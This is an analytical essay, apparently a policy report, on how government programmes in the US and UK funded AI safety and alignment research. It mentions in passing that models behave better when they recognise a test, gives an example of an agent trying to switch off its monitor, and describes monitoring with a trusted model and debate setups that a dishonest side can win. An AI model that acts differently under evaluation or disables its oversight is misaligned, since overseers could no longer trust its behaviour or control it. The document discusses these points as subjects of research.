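His model divides academic AI research into capabilities work (a share C) and short-term safety work (S). Some capabilities work also helps short-term safety (CS), and some short-term safety work also helps with advanced systems (SL). The relevant share of all academic AI research is then

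C × CS × SL + S × SL.

The estimate is proportional to SL, which multiplies both terms. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, C is 95%, S is 5% and CS is 5%. If SL is 10%, the relevant work equals that of about 880 academics. Leech then cut the value of this work by 80% because the people doing it were not thinking about advanced AI. That leaves the equivalent of 176 alignment researchers, more than three times the size of the field in 2020. If SL is 1%, the equivalent is 18 researchers. No one has measured SL, and Leech had high confidence only that the contribution was notable.

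The main reply was that alignment needs people who concentrate on it, and that researchers working on something else will rarely solve its central problems by accident. One critic doubted that most of the neighbouring areas on Leech's list mattered much for advanced systems. Another guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work by value. That still leaves a substantial share for others, since with 50 dedicated researchers, the remaining 30% would equal the work of about 21 more.

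Even if Leech is right about the total, public money could have been a poor way to increase it. On his more generous figures, 90,000 people produce as much progress as 176 alignment researchers, so funding another 200 typical AI academics would add less than half an alignment researcher's worth. Money restricted to short-term safety would do better. The 180 newcomers in the invented example who didn't work on alignment directly would then add as much as three or four alignment researchers, if 10% of their work transferred and Leech's discount was right. That alone is too little to justify a programme, and much less than the 20 who worked on alignment directly would add.

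People also disagreed about the supervision of students. Leech thought universities' many senior researchers were a great advantage, because the dedicated field had too few people to train beginners. A critic answered that most people doing safety research at universities had supervisors without much insight into long-term alignment. Both could be true of the same department, where a student might learn to run a good experiment but get little help choosing one.

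### Safety tests that follow general ability

Another objection is that some neighbouring research would have happened anyway, as a by-product of making AI more capable. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues examined this in a paper on "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. They gave many models standard ability tests, combined each model's results into one general score, and checked how closely scores on safety tests followed it.

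Scores on several safety tests followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions Evans helped create that are designed to elicit common misconceptions. Scores on others did not, including tests for social bias and for resistance to users who try to get around a model's restrictions. By this measure, some fairness and robustness work was less redundant than work closer to alignment, because companies could not expect bigger models to solve the problems it addressed.

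A problem can still be important when scores on tests for it correlate strongly with general ability, and that correlation can change. When Evans and his colleagues published TruthfulQA in 2021, larger models tended to do worse on it, so a funder then would have had good reason to think that scale would not solve the problem. The models in Ren's study are also old now. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did. Even a test that is independent of general ability can therefore give a false picture of how a system behaves in use.

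### How much could anyone have done before language models?

Most alignment experiments now use large language models, which hardly existed in a useful form before 2020, so public money in 2016 might have paid for research on the wrong systems. Owen Cotton-Barratt won one of the 2015 grants to work on this problem of timing. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives his argument that direct work on safety is better if human-level AI will come soon, while theory and training people matter more if it is far off. In his view, researchers can return to distant problems later, with more help, but have only one chance to prepare for an early arrival.

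In 2015 and 2016, experts disagreed about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Selman wrote in his grant proposal that there was a general consensus that it would arrive within one or two decades, while the federal task force reported that most researchers thought general AI was still decades away. Officials who accepted the second view would have had a reason to fund students and basic theory, which may have been the safer investment whichever view was correct.

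Some early work carried over to language models. Christiano and his colleagues first tested training from human comparisons on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and others later adapted it to language models. Researchers who had learned to trace the computations in small parts of an image network later took up the same project in language models, though they needed new tools. Tools for verifying small networks have been much harder to scale up. MIRI's work on logic was meant to apply to any advanced system, and because it was so general, it gave little guidance on the systems that companies built.

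Nobody could study whether a model recognises a safety test, or whether it conceals its reasoning, until there were models capable of either. A programme with a large budget for experiments in 2016 would have spent much of it on game-playing agents and image classifiers, and many of the detailed results would be of little use today.

The students trained with earlier government funding would have stayed useful for longer than the research results it paid for. Someone who began a four-year doctorate in 2016 would have finished in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, and could have moved to language models at the start of a career. The benefit to alignment would have depended on whether the student had learned to think about a system's goals. A student who had spent those years making image classifiers robust to snow would have been just as free to move, but would have had less reason to choose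 alignment.

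## The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, 2023–2024

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, the NSF opened a programme much like the reference case. It offered $10 million a year for two years, relied on outside reviewers and had safety in its title. But it came five to eight years later, when the field was much larger and had language models to study. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals on the safety of any system with a machine learning component, such as a car that steers by camera.

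Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the budget, for research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems, and the government paid the rest. The partners negotiated for a year. The NSF described the programme as building on goals it shared with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's money. The donors had little control over who received the grants. Their staff could watch the review and read the unsigned reports, but the NSF ran the process and made the decisions. They had no seat like Dario Amodei's on the 2015 panel, so their main influence was on the wording of the call for proposals.

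### What the call let in and kept out

The NSF wanted developers to prevent "silent failures" as well as obvious ones such as crashes. One of its examples was a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a good short description of the alignment problem. A system that tampers with its reward sensor instead of doing its task would fit that description.

The NSF also invited methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, to find behaviour that external tests would miss, and for altering that logic directly. Evan Murphy had wanted a whole programme on this subject in 2022. The NSF also included monitoring, even for hazards that a system's designers had not foreseen.

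But the phrase about unintended objectives appeared only once, in the introduction. The NSF's examples of safety were robustness, reliability amid uncertainty, resilience to rare disasters, safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings and reliability when people make mistakes. Applicants could propose other kinds of safety, but the examples mostly concern systems that might fail at their task rather than succeed at the wrong one.

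The programme excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, perhaps because the NSF had other programmes for computer security. This ruled out studies of users who trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. It was less clear whether applicants could study deceptive models, which alignment researchers sometimes treat as adversaries of their overseers. The exclusion concerned attacks on the system, so research on protecting people from a deceptive model was probably allowed, but a cautious applicant might have avoided the subject.

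The NSF also refused proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. A more accurate vision system helps a car avoid pedestrians, but under this rule improving its accuracy is not safety research. Richard Ren and colleagues made a similar distinction the following year in work on safetywashing. The rule partly addressed John Wentworth's fear that public money would speed up capabilities research, but the NSF had asked for tools for understanding how models work, and such tools can also help people build stronger models.

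### A safety property stated in advance

Every applicant had to state an end-to-end safety property, which normally means a property of the whole system in use. Proof that a car's network recognises stop signs would not be enough if the brakes might respond too late. Applicants had to state the property in plain English and base it on either precise mathematics or experiment. They also had to do the following:

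- describe the learning components and why they suited the system
- explain why the property was critical
- list the assumptions about the environment under which it would hold
- provide a technique for establishing how far the system had the property
- validate the technique through rigorous simulation, prototypes and work with an actual system, though a scaled-down one would do.

The NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of four compulsory sections on these points.

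The NSF did not require proof for every possible input, which it thought might be impossible. Evidence from tests could suffice if the conditions were realistic and suitably pessimistic. Suppose a team wants to show that a drone avoids collisions on at least 99.9% of its flights. A drone that fell short would have less than a 0.999ⁿ chance of completing n flights without a collision. That chance drops below 5% at 2,995 flights, so about 3,000 collision-free flights would support the claim with 95% confidence.

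The calculation assumes that later flights will resemble the tests. Being watched by engineers can't make a drone behave better, but some language models recognise when they are being tested, so 3,000 honest answers from one of them would be weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere.

Some alignment researchers wanted guarantees as much as the NSF did. CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, proposed research towards "provably safe and beneficial" AI in *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, its plan for a meeting during the earlier Accelerator campaign. However, much alignment research still lacked a specification that a system could be proved to meet.

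### Three imagined proposals

Three invented proposals for the first deadline, in May 2023, show how the requirements would have worked in practice.

| | Certified drone controller | Interpretability study of a language model | Theory of overseeing smarter systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety property | The drone stays two metres from obstacles on 99.9% of flights | Fewer than 1% of the answers that reach users are false | A supervisor who hears two stronger systems argue accepts a false answer less than 5% of the time |
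| Assumptions | Moderate wind and working sensors | Factual questions like those in the tests | One of the two systems argues for the truth |
| Technique | Calculating every position the drone could reach in the next few seconds | A detector that reads the model's internal activity and withholds suspect answers | A mathematical proof about the rules of the argument |
| Validation | Simulation, then real flights | Questions with known answers, put to a real model | None, unless the team adds an experiment |

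The drone proposal meets every requirement without adjustment. Control engineers already define a safe region, list their assumptions and prove that a machine stays inside the region, so a team could have written the compulsory sections from its earlier papers.

The interpretability study meets the programme's requirements only after a redesign. Researchers trying to learn what a network computes do not know what they will find, so they cannot state a safety property in advance. The version in the table solves this by having the team build a detector for false answers, which gives a clear, testable result. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If the detector catches 95 of the false answers and wrongly withholds 45 true ones, users receive 860 answers, of which five, or 0.6%, are false. But the team must now spend much of its time tuning the detector on questions that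 people can already answer, when alignment researchers most need one that works on questions people can't answer.

A purely theoretical proposal on oversight could state a precise property and precise assumptions, but it would fail the validation requirement, because in 2023 nobody had a system smarter than its supervisors to test it on. The NSF allowed scaled-down systems, however, so the team could ask people without specialist knowledge to supervise a model on specialist problems whose answers the researchers know. The proposal could then meet every requirement, provided the reviewers accepted this experiment as a substitute for testing on a smarter system. Benja Fallenstein's 2015 project on agents that accept correction would have had a more basic problem, because one of its aims was to find a precise definition of such an agent.

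### The first eleven awards

The NSF had planned nine awards in the first round but made eleven, worth $10.9 million in total, an average of just under $1 million. It announced them on 31 October 2023, five months after the deadline (NSF, 2023).

| Main subject | Awards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 6 | Testing self-driving software on rare but realistic dangers |
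| Generative models | 2 | Checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT |
| Power systems | 1 | Cooperative decisions during rare events |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | Adding safety guarantees to a general training method |
| Unfamiliar data | 1 | Detecting inputs unlike the training data |

Eight of the eleven projects concern machines, power systems or methods for controlling them. Researchers at Nebraska and Augusta, for instance, planned to assess a system's safety with both a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical score. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* lists collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid.

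A team from Illinois and South Carolina planned to switch control of a car or aircraft between a high-performance learning controller and a safer one, according to Illinois MechSE, the engineering department leading the project. Alignment researchers have a similar idea, in which a weaker but trusted model monitors a stronger one. But engineers can calculate when an aircraft is about to leave safe flight, whereas a weaker model may not detect when a stronger one is doing something dangerous.

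Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes a Pennsylvania project in which Nikolai Matni and George Pappas use "end-to-end" in an unusual sense, to mean the whole cycle of designing a system, using it and redesigning it. They first train a four-legged robot for problems they can foresee. When it later slips on a patch of oil, they use the data to improve the next version. Matni expected some losses: "I'm okay with losing a few robots". This is a sensible way to build robots, but it depends on surviving each failure and learning from it, and alignment researchers worry about systems whose first serious failure might prevent any correction.

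The Harvard award is the best candidate for on-target work. Its title refers to safety for generative AI in the "near and long term", and the team aimed to ensure that systems would behave as intended. The other generative project, at UCLA and Illinois, aimed to verify that a model's output obeys set constraints. NSF also expected it to reduce bias, align systems with human values and build public trust. Counting one or both of these projects gives an on-target share of 9–18%, compared with 41–59% among the technical projects in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. Both counts rest on short summaries, but reclassifying a few doubtful cases would not close the gap.

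### The second round and its research

University announcements and award records confirm four second-round projects: two at Illinois, on language models and on networks that learn from graphs; one at Purdue, on testing self-driving cars; and one at Georgia Tech and other universities, on control. The agenda for ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, a February 2025 meeting of the programme's investigators, suggests five more. Their speakers presented as funded investigators, on topics that match none of the first eleven awards. These would bring the total to nine, the number the NSF had planned.

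Four of the nine new projects concern robots, vehicles or control, compared with eight of eleven in the first round. With so few projects, the drop could easily be due to chance. Two of the new projects come close to alignment. A Utah researcher is working on guarantees for systems that learn their rewards, and one at Oregon State is working on matching a system's norms to those of the people around it. Similar projects on learning what people want were part of the on-target group in 2015.

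Counting those two, three or four of the 20 projects were alignment research. They received about $1 million each, or $3–4 million in total. Open Philanthropy could have funded slightly more alignment research by spending its $5 million directly, if it had found enough good projects. But it would have lost the 16 or 17 projects in neighbouring areas and whatever standing the NSF's name gave the subject. Whether the partnership was a good bargain for alignment therefore depends mostly on the value of those projects and that standing, which nobody has measured.

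The language model project at Illinois, which received $800,000 according to Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, was among the few to take up the NSF's invitation to alter a model's internals. Han Zhao, who leads it, explained the method in a talk, *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching* (2025). Training a general model on task i changes its parameters from θ_pre to θ_i, and the difference, τ_i = θ_i − θ_pre, is a task vector. Engineers can combine several tasks in one model by adding a weighted average of their vectors to the original parameters:

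θ_m = θ_pre + Σ α_i τ_i, where each α_i ≥ 0 and the α_i sum to 1.

Zhao's group also tries to locate the small subset of parameters that matters for each task. Locating these parameters could help engineers add or remove a behaviour they have already identified, but it does not by itself reveal what objective a model is pursuing.

The other Illinois award was also for $800,000. *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025), written by the award's leaders, defines safety as "performance assurance against hazards", meaning outside disturbances and changes in the data. This is robustness research. *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* (Adams, 2024) nevertheless describes the money as a grant from the "NSF AI-Safety program". The term "AI safety" was broadening here much as "nanotechnology" had.

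There are also hints of relabelling. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* reproduces the control project's abstract, which repeats sentences from the call almost word for word and then proposes to use control theory and formal methods. The repetition shows that the applicants had read the call carefully, but it doesn't prove that the grant left their research unchanged.

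Most of the talks in 2025 were about control, verification or testing. Matni presented a result on how efficiently engineers can prepare a controller for an unknown system by training it on many simulated variations. The Harvard speaker discussed watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify text or images as machine-made. He presented a proof that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can always remove the pattern without spoiling the text or image. This matters for efforts to use watermarks against fraud or misinformation, but it does not help designers make a system pursue the right goal, although it came from the project that had looked closest to alignment.

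### Wording, reviewers or applicants

The NSF may have got what it wanted. When Michael Littman, who directed one of the three NSF divisions behind the programme, discussed it with Federal News Network, the network described its aim as applying safety principles from bridges and airplanes to software. Rajeev Alur, who organised the investigators' meeting, and the leaders of its working groups wrote up the discussions in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). The report calls the safety of control systems and robots the "catalyst" for the programme. If so, the phrases about unintended objectives and internal logic widened a programme that was mainly about such systems.

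The wording also favoured control engineers in practical ways. Applicants had only three months before the first deadline, which was enough for a group that already worked with safety properties and test machines to write a strong proposal. For grants above $800,000, the NSF required an experiment on an actual system, which suited laboratories with robots.

No first-round project has interpretability as its main subject. But the wording cannot fully explain this, because it allowed interpretability, and a good proposal could have met the requirements. Either few people proposed such work or the reviewers turned it down.

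A shortage of applicants is plausible. The NSF accepted proposals only from American universities and non-profit organisations, so interpretability teams at AI companies and researchers at Oxford could not apply. Each person could join only one proposal per round, which limited what a small group of alignment professors could submit. Far more researchers were available in control and verification. The NSF had sponsored a meeting on safety and trust in AI in September 2022, and CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* describes the meeting's emphasis as formal methods, verification and theory. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme had also been funding similar research since 2017.

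The 2015 grants are evidence that a shortage of researchers doesn't fully explain the fall in the on-target share. The field was much smaller then, yet the Future of Life Institute found more on-target projects than the NSF did. It accepted applicants from abroad, and MIRI had few other sources of money. The institute also asked for research on "beneficial" AI and did not require a validated safety property, which probably accounts for some of the fall.

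NSF programme officers normally choose three to ten outside experts in the fields a proposal covers to review it. Alur and colleagues report that most of the programme's investigators had backgrounds in control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control. If the reviewers had similar backgrounds, the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues suggests that they were more likely to choose poorly among the alignment proposals than to mark them all down. They may have favoured their own subject, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

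The NSF does not publish a list of rejected proposals, so the public record does not show whether reviewers treated alignment proposals differently from others. Suppose 100 teams applied in the first round and 11 won, one of them with an alignment proposal. If ten of the proposals were on alignment, they succeeded 10% of the time and the others 11%, so the reviewers treated both alike. If 40 were on alignment, they succeeded 2.5% of the time and the others 17%. The list of winners would be the same in both cases. Open Philanthropy had access to the proposals and reviews, so it may know which case is closer to the truth, but its public description of the grant is only two sentences long.

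On the available evidence, the applicants and the call's wording probably mattered more than the reviewers. The call attracted people who could already state and test a safety property, and in 2023 most of those people worked on machines. The programme probably displaced very few alignment researchers, because its winners mostly came from other fields and stayed in them. By the formula for the invented field of 50, that is a small gain in alignment research, and it was expensive at $20 million unless the work in neighbouring fields was also useful.

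### After the second round

The University of Pennsylvania's ASSET Center, which hosted the investigators' meeting in 2025, said the meeting's purpose was "to broaden the scope" of the programme. The organisers invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory, and devoted one of the four working groups to attacks and defences, which the NSF had excluded two years earlier.

The participants used several definitions of safety. For some, it meant that a machine stays within set limits, such as a drone not hitting the ceiling. For others, it meant resistance to attack, or systems that people can understand and trust. The last definition included the view that a model which gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. This view is close to the concern in alignment research that a system can behave well in every test while pursuing the wrong goal.

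Alur and colleagues then proposed a larger research agenda. They argued that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, so it suits public funding. Their main research problems include measuring a model's uncertainty, monitoring systems in use, defending AI agents against attack and using interpretability in that defence, but not supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. With a wider choice of experts, the agenda moved from robots towards language models, but less towards alignment.

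The NSF does not seem to have renewed the programme. The call covered only 2023 and 2024, and its NSF page is now labelled "archived" and names no successor. The American calls from 2025 onwards belong to other programmes. The Purdue and Georgia Tech grants run until September 2027, according to CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems. A student who started a doctorate on one of these grants in October 2024 would have three years before it ended, and no further round of the programme to apply to.

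## Two British programmes: Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project

Most of the NSF's awards went to control engineers, who could already state and test a safety property. In Britain, two government agencies let people from the alignment field write the calls for proposals. In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a programme built around one man's theory of how to make powerful AI safe. In 2025, the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, opened the Alignment Project, which funded research based on many different theories.

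### Dalrymple's bet on proof

ARIA uses the programme director model, and for Safeguarded AI it appointed David Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and has spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee the behaviour of AI. ARIA's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Over the three and a half years from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, that is about £17 million ($22 million) a year, which is within the range of the reference programme.

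Dalrymple wanted to get useful work out of a powerful AI system without trusting it. Suppose an electricity company wants such a system to run part of the grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI system proposes a way of running the grid and supplies a certificate, which is evidence that the proposal meets the specification. A small program that people can inspect then checks the certificate, and only proposals that pass reach the grid. The programme calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

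One kind of certificate gives every state of the grid a risk score, V. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in any state that counts as a blackout. The certificate must also show that, from any state, the average score one step later is no higher than the current one:

E[V(next state) | current state] ≤ V(current state).

If the grid starts in a state where V = 0.001, the chance that it ever has a blackout is at most 0.1%. If each run is stopped at its first blackout, the average score cannot rise above 0.001. Every run that ends in a blackout has a score of at least 1, so at most one run in 1,000 can end that way. Finding a suitable V for a real grid may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, includes certificates of this kind in the programme's revised thesis (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026).

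The approach tackles the hardest part of alignment, because people can rely on the check even if they could never have found the certificate themselves. But the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification, and nobody can yet specify a goal such as not manipulating people. Dalrymple's plan avoided this problem by giving AI systems only jobs that people could specify, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning a clinical trial.

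The plan therefore also needed governments and companies to agree to release powerful systems only behind a gatekeeper. They might agree if the demonstrations showed that AI was still valuable with that restriction. Without an agreement, a company could put a gatekeeper on its grid controller and sell an unrestricted chatbot built on the same model.

### The change of direction

The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to build AI systems that could use the tools, and applications. For the second part, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit. It offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

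ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the skills he had planned to pay for. When he told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed on a call soon afterwards. Nearly a third of the programme's budget moved to the tools.

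ARIA then changed the applications, dropping a planned second call on physical systems such as energy networks and making cybersecurity the main focus. It explained that the programme had rested partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and that rapid progress had falsified this hypothesis. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

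| | Plan in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Models and proofs for the control of physical systems | A wider toolkit, covering software and hardware too, with £18m more |
| Machine learning | £18m for one non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Energy, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first; existing projects run to completion |
| How it would reduce AI risk | Agreement to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Stronger defences for society |

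A new call opened in September 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page. Teams will use AI to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack the results. DARPA's HACMS programme set a good precedent by producing formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks, including on a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much human effort for large systems, and ARIA hopes that AI will make them practical.

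This is mostly assurance rather than alignment research. A verified firewall protects a power station from hackers, including AI-assisted ones, but it doesn't make an AI system pursue its designers' goals. Some of the tools are closer to alignment. One strand is meant to help a small human team follow research that AI agents carry out far faster than people could. Dalrymple also argued that a model trained on feedback from a proof checker would find it hard to cheat, because it must prove that its code is correct in all cases, not just the tested ones.

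He expected AI companies to use the same tools to train more capable models, and called this a "win-win". John Wentworth would presumably have seen it as a drawback, since he feared that public money for alignment would speed up capabilities research. Both could be right, about different skills. A model that writes provably correct code is safer to use as a programmer, but it may also be more useful for building the next model.

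### When one person's theory sets the scope

A review panel would probably not have funded the original programme. Its tools are based on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures combine, and it aimed to find a common mathematical language for systems as different as electronic circuits and epidemics. Reviewers in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the teams as experts in category theory, formal verification and the social side of the technology, so the director model funded work that ordinary review tends to avoid.

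It also let ARIA react quickly. The NSF set its programme's terms in February 2023 and used the same call for two rounds, whereas Dalrymple could abandon a large part of his plan within weeks of deciding that the technology had overtaken it. A public programme that started in 2016 would have needed this freedom around 2020, when language models made much of the work on game-playing agents look dated.

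The drawback is that the whole programme depended on Dalrymple's forecasts about technology and politics. When these turned out to be wrong, the portfolio had no interpretability project or oversight experiment to fall back on, and most of the money moved away from alignment, even though the mathematics itself had not failed. A researcher who thought proof was the wrong approach could never have won a Safeguarded AI grant, however good the proposal.

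A director's opinions can also change. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. ARIA had already cancelled the machine learning award, so there is no proof that the new estimate caused the change of direction. Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. She had helped to run the programme since before it began, which made the handover smooth but also meant that the new director worked from the same theory.

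### Two questions about harmful actions

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025. Its founders avoided betting on one theory by defining the fund's subject through two questions. In UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, applicants had to address at least one of them:

1. How can people prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even when the systems may attempt them?
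2. How can people design AI systems that do not attempt such actions in the first place?

An AI agent that writes software for a company might try to switch off the program that monitors it. Work on the first question might produce another model that reads each of the agent's commands and blocks the dangerous ones, an approach researchers often call control. Work on the second question would change the agent's training so that it never tries to switch off the monitor. Under a strict definition, only the second is alignment research, because a contained agent still has the wrong goal. The count of on-target grants among the Future of Life Institute's 2015 awards included work on controlling advanced systems, and the same rule would include work on both questions.

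The word "attempt" narrows the scope considerably. An image classifier that misses a stop sign in the snow has not attempted anything, so a group studying such failures would have trouble describing them in the fund's terms. Most of the safety examples in the NSF's call had concerned failures of this kind.

The institute did not ask applicants to state a safety property in advance or to validate their work on a working system. Of the three proposals imagined for the NSF, the theory of overseeing smarter systems would have fitted the Alignment Project unchanged. So would the interpretability study, which would not have had to be recast as a detector of false answers. The certified drone controller, which suited the NSF best, would not have fitted.

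The list grouped research areas by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental. The disciplines included computational complexity, cryptography, game theory, economics and cognitive science, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Specialists could go straight to the questions in a familiar subject without first learning the vocabulary of alignment research.

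An experiment that Geoffrey Irving described to 80,000 Hours shows why such different subjects might help. Irving was the institute's chief scientist until 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI. One idea for supervising a system smarter than its overseer is to have two such systems debate in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest side will win. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this with two human debaters, who argued about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know it. Barnes found and fixed several ways for the dishonest debater to win but got stuck on one, in which the dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. If the honest debater said something must be wrong, the other could demand to know exactly what.

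Irving says nobody has a good solution. A complexity theorist can study which rules of debate would let a judge with limited time reach the right answer. An economist can study whether the rules reward honesty, and a cognitive scientist can study when human judges are misled. Each would be doing alignment research with skills that were scarce in the existing field.

### How the institute chose

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains how it chose among them. It scored every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants worked with the institute's staff on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60 to fund, from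 eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | more than 800 | – |
| Shortlisted | 101 | under 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% |

Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed only a week for it, from the deadline on 10 September to the results on 17 September. If staff kept to that schedule, they had to review about 160 applications per working day. That is a very rough filter for unfamiliar ideas, and it would have been even rougher if the reviewers hadn't known the subject. The later stages were more careful. Successful applicants could also consult an expert from the institute throughout the project.

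In this form of panel review, people from the alignment field made the first selection. This nearly answers Larks's 2022 worry about reviewers with impressive qualifications but little understanding of the problem. The institute also played a role that Dario Amodei had played informally in 2015, when he argued for proposals that the Future of Life Institute's other reviewers might have rejected.

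Ministers described the fund rather differently from the people who ran it. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, they promised that alignment would build public trust and support the adoption of AI systems that raise productivity. The Alignment Project's political case was more conventional than its research, the reverse of the American nanotechnology programme, where an ambitious political case accompanied mostly conventional research.

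### Whose £27 million?

The Alignment Project started with just over £15 million in July 2025 and had £27 million by February 2026. A government institute ran it, but much of the money may not have come from governments.

| Type of supporter | Members |
|---|---|
| Government bodies | AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic |
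| Charities, funds and investors | Schmidt Sciences, CIFAR, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, which is 21% of the total and nearly half of the money added after the fund's launch. The announcements give no amount for any other supporter. State money was therefore at most £21.4 million, and less if any other company or charity gave cash. Amazon and Anthropic contributed computing resources at the launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, but it is unclear whether the total includes the value of those resources.

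Some of the partners' funding reached researchers through a national programme rather than a common fund. Amii (2026) announced that its researchers Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, two of the four Canadian recipients, got their money from the Canadian institute's research programme, which CIFAR runs. Canada may have joined partly to support its own researchers.

OpenAI was paying for research into the risks of systems like its own. It said its money would not influence the choice of projects, and Renaissance Philanthropy administered the grant. No one has produced evidence of interference. OpenAI is more likely to affect the programme through future funding, since it gave a fifth of the budget and could weaken the programme by not giving again.

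Private donors might have given less if there had been an early public programme. The Alignment Project attracted private money, as the NSF's programme had, though OpenAI or the charities might otherwise have paid for similar research directly.

### What the money bought

The institute described three of its 60 projects in detail.

| Project | Recipients | On target? | New to alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
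| A "Scientist AI" that explains and checks its reasoning | LawZero, a non-profit | Yes | No |
| Rules and incentives for AI systems | Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere | Yes | Apparently |
| More predictable training | Researchers at Stanford | Doubtful | Apparently |

LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and the other checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to act on its own account, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. This is clearly alignment research. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The announcement mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board in the selection process but lists no role for the advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with few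 senior people.

The economists, led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, study how to design rules when the participants know different things. One of their questions, which has no real equivalent among people, is how an AI system's behaviour might change if its owner makes it forget part of its past. The project applies established methods to a new subject, alignment and control.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. With existing optimisers, researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. The new optimiser's solutions should follow a known probability distribution, which the team hopes to use to steer training towards aligned solutions. But Silverstein and a colleague had already developed the method, and the project will also examine whether a related change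 makes training faster and models better. The project could be an important new route to alignment, or general machine learning research with a safety application. The NSF would have rejected it if the safety benefit came mainly from better performance.

The institute picked these three projects to show its range, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all 60 is on target. But even if only a third are, the fund will have supported 20 on-target projects, compared with three or four across both rounds of the NSF programme. At the average of £450,000 a project, those 20 would receive £9 million.

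Two of the three projects went to researchers from outside the field, and the institute invited anyone who saw a connection between their work and its questions. This also gave researchers an opening to relabel existing work as alignment research, so the fund had to rely mainly on screening for relevance to keep such proposals out. The grants were between £50,000 and £1 million, well below Myers's figure of $4 million for redirecting an established scientist. The fund may have avoided the need for such large grants by bringing the topic closer to researchers' existing work, so that Bergemann and Morris could apply as economists.

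### The second round

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said applications for another round would open that summer. By mid-August, its *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

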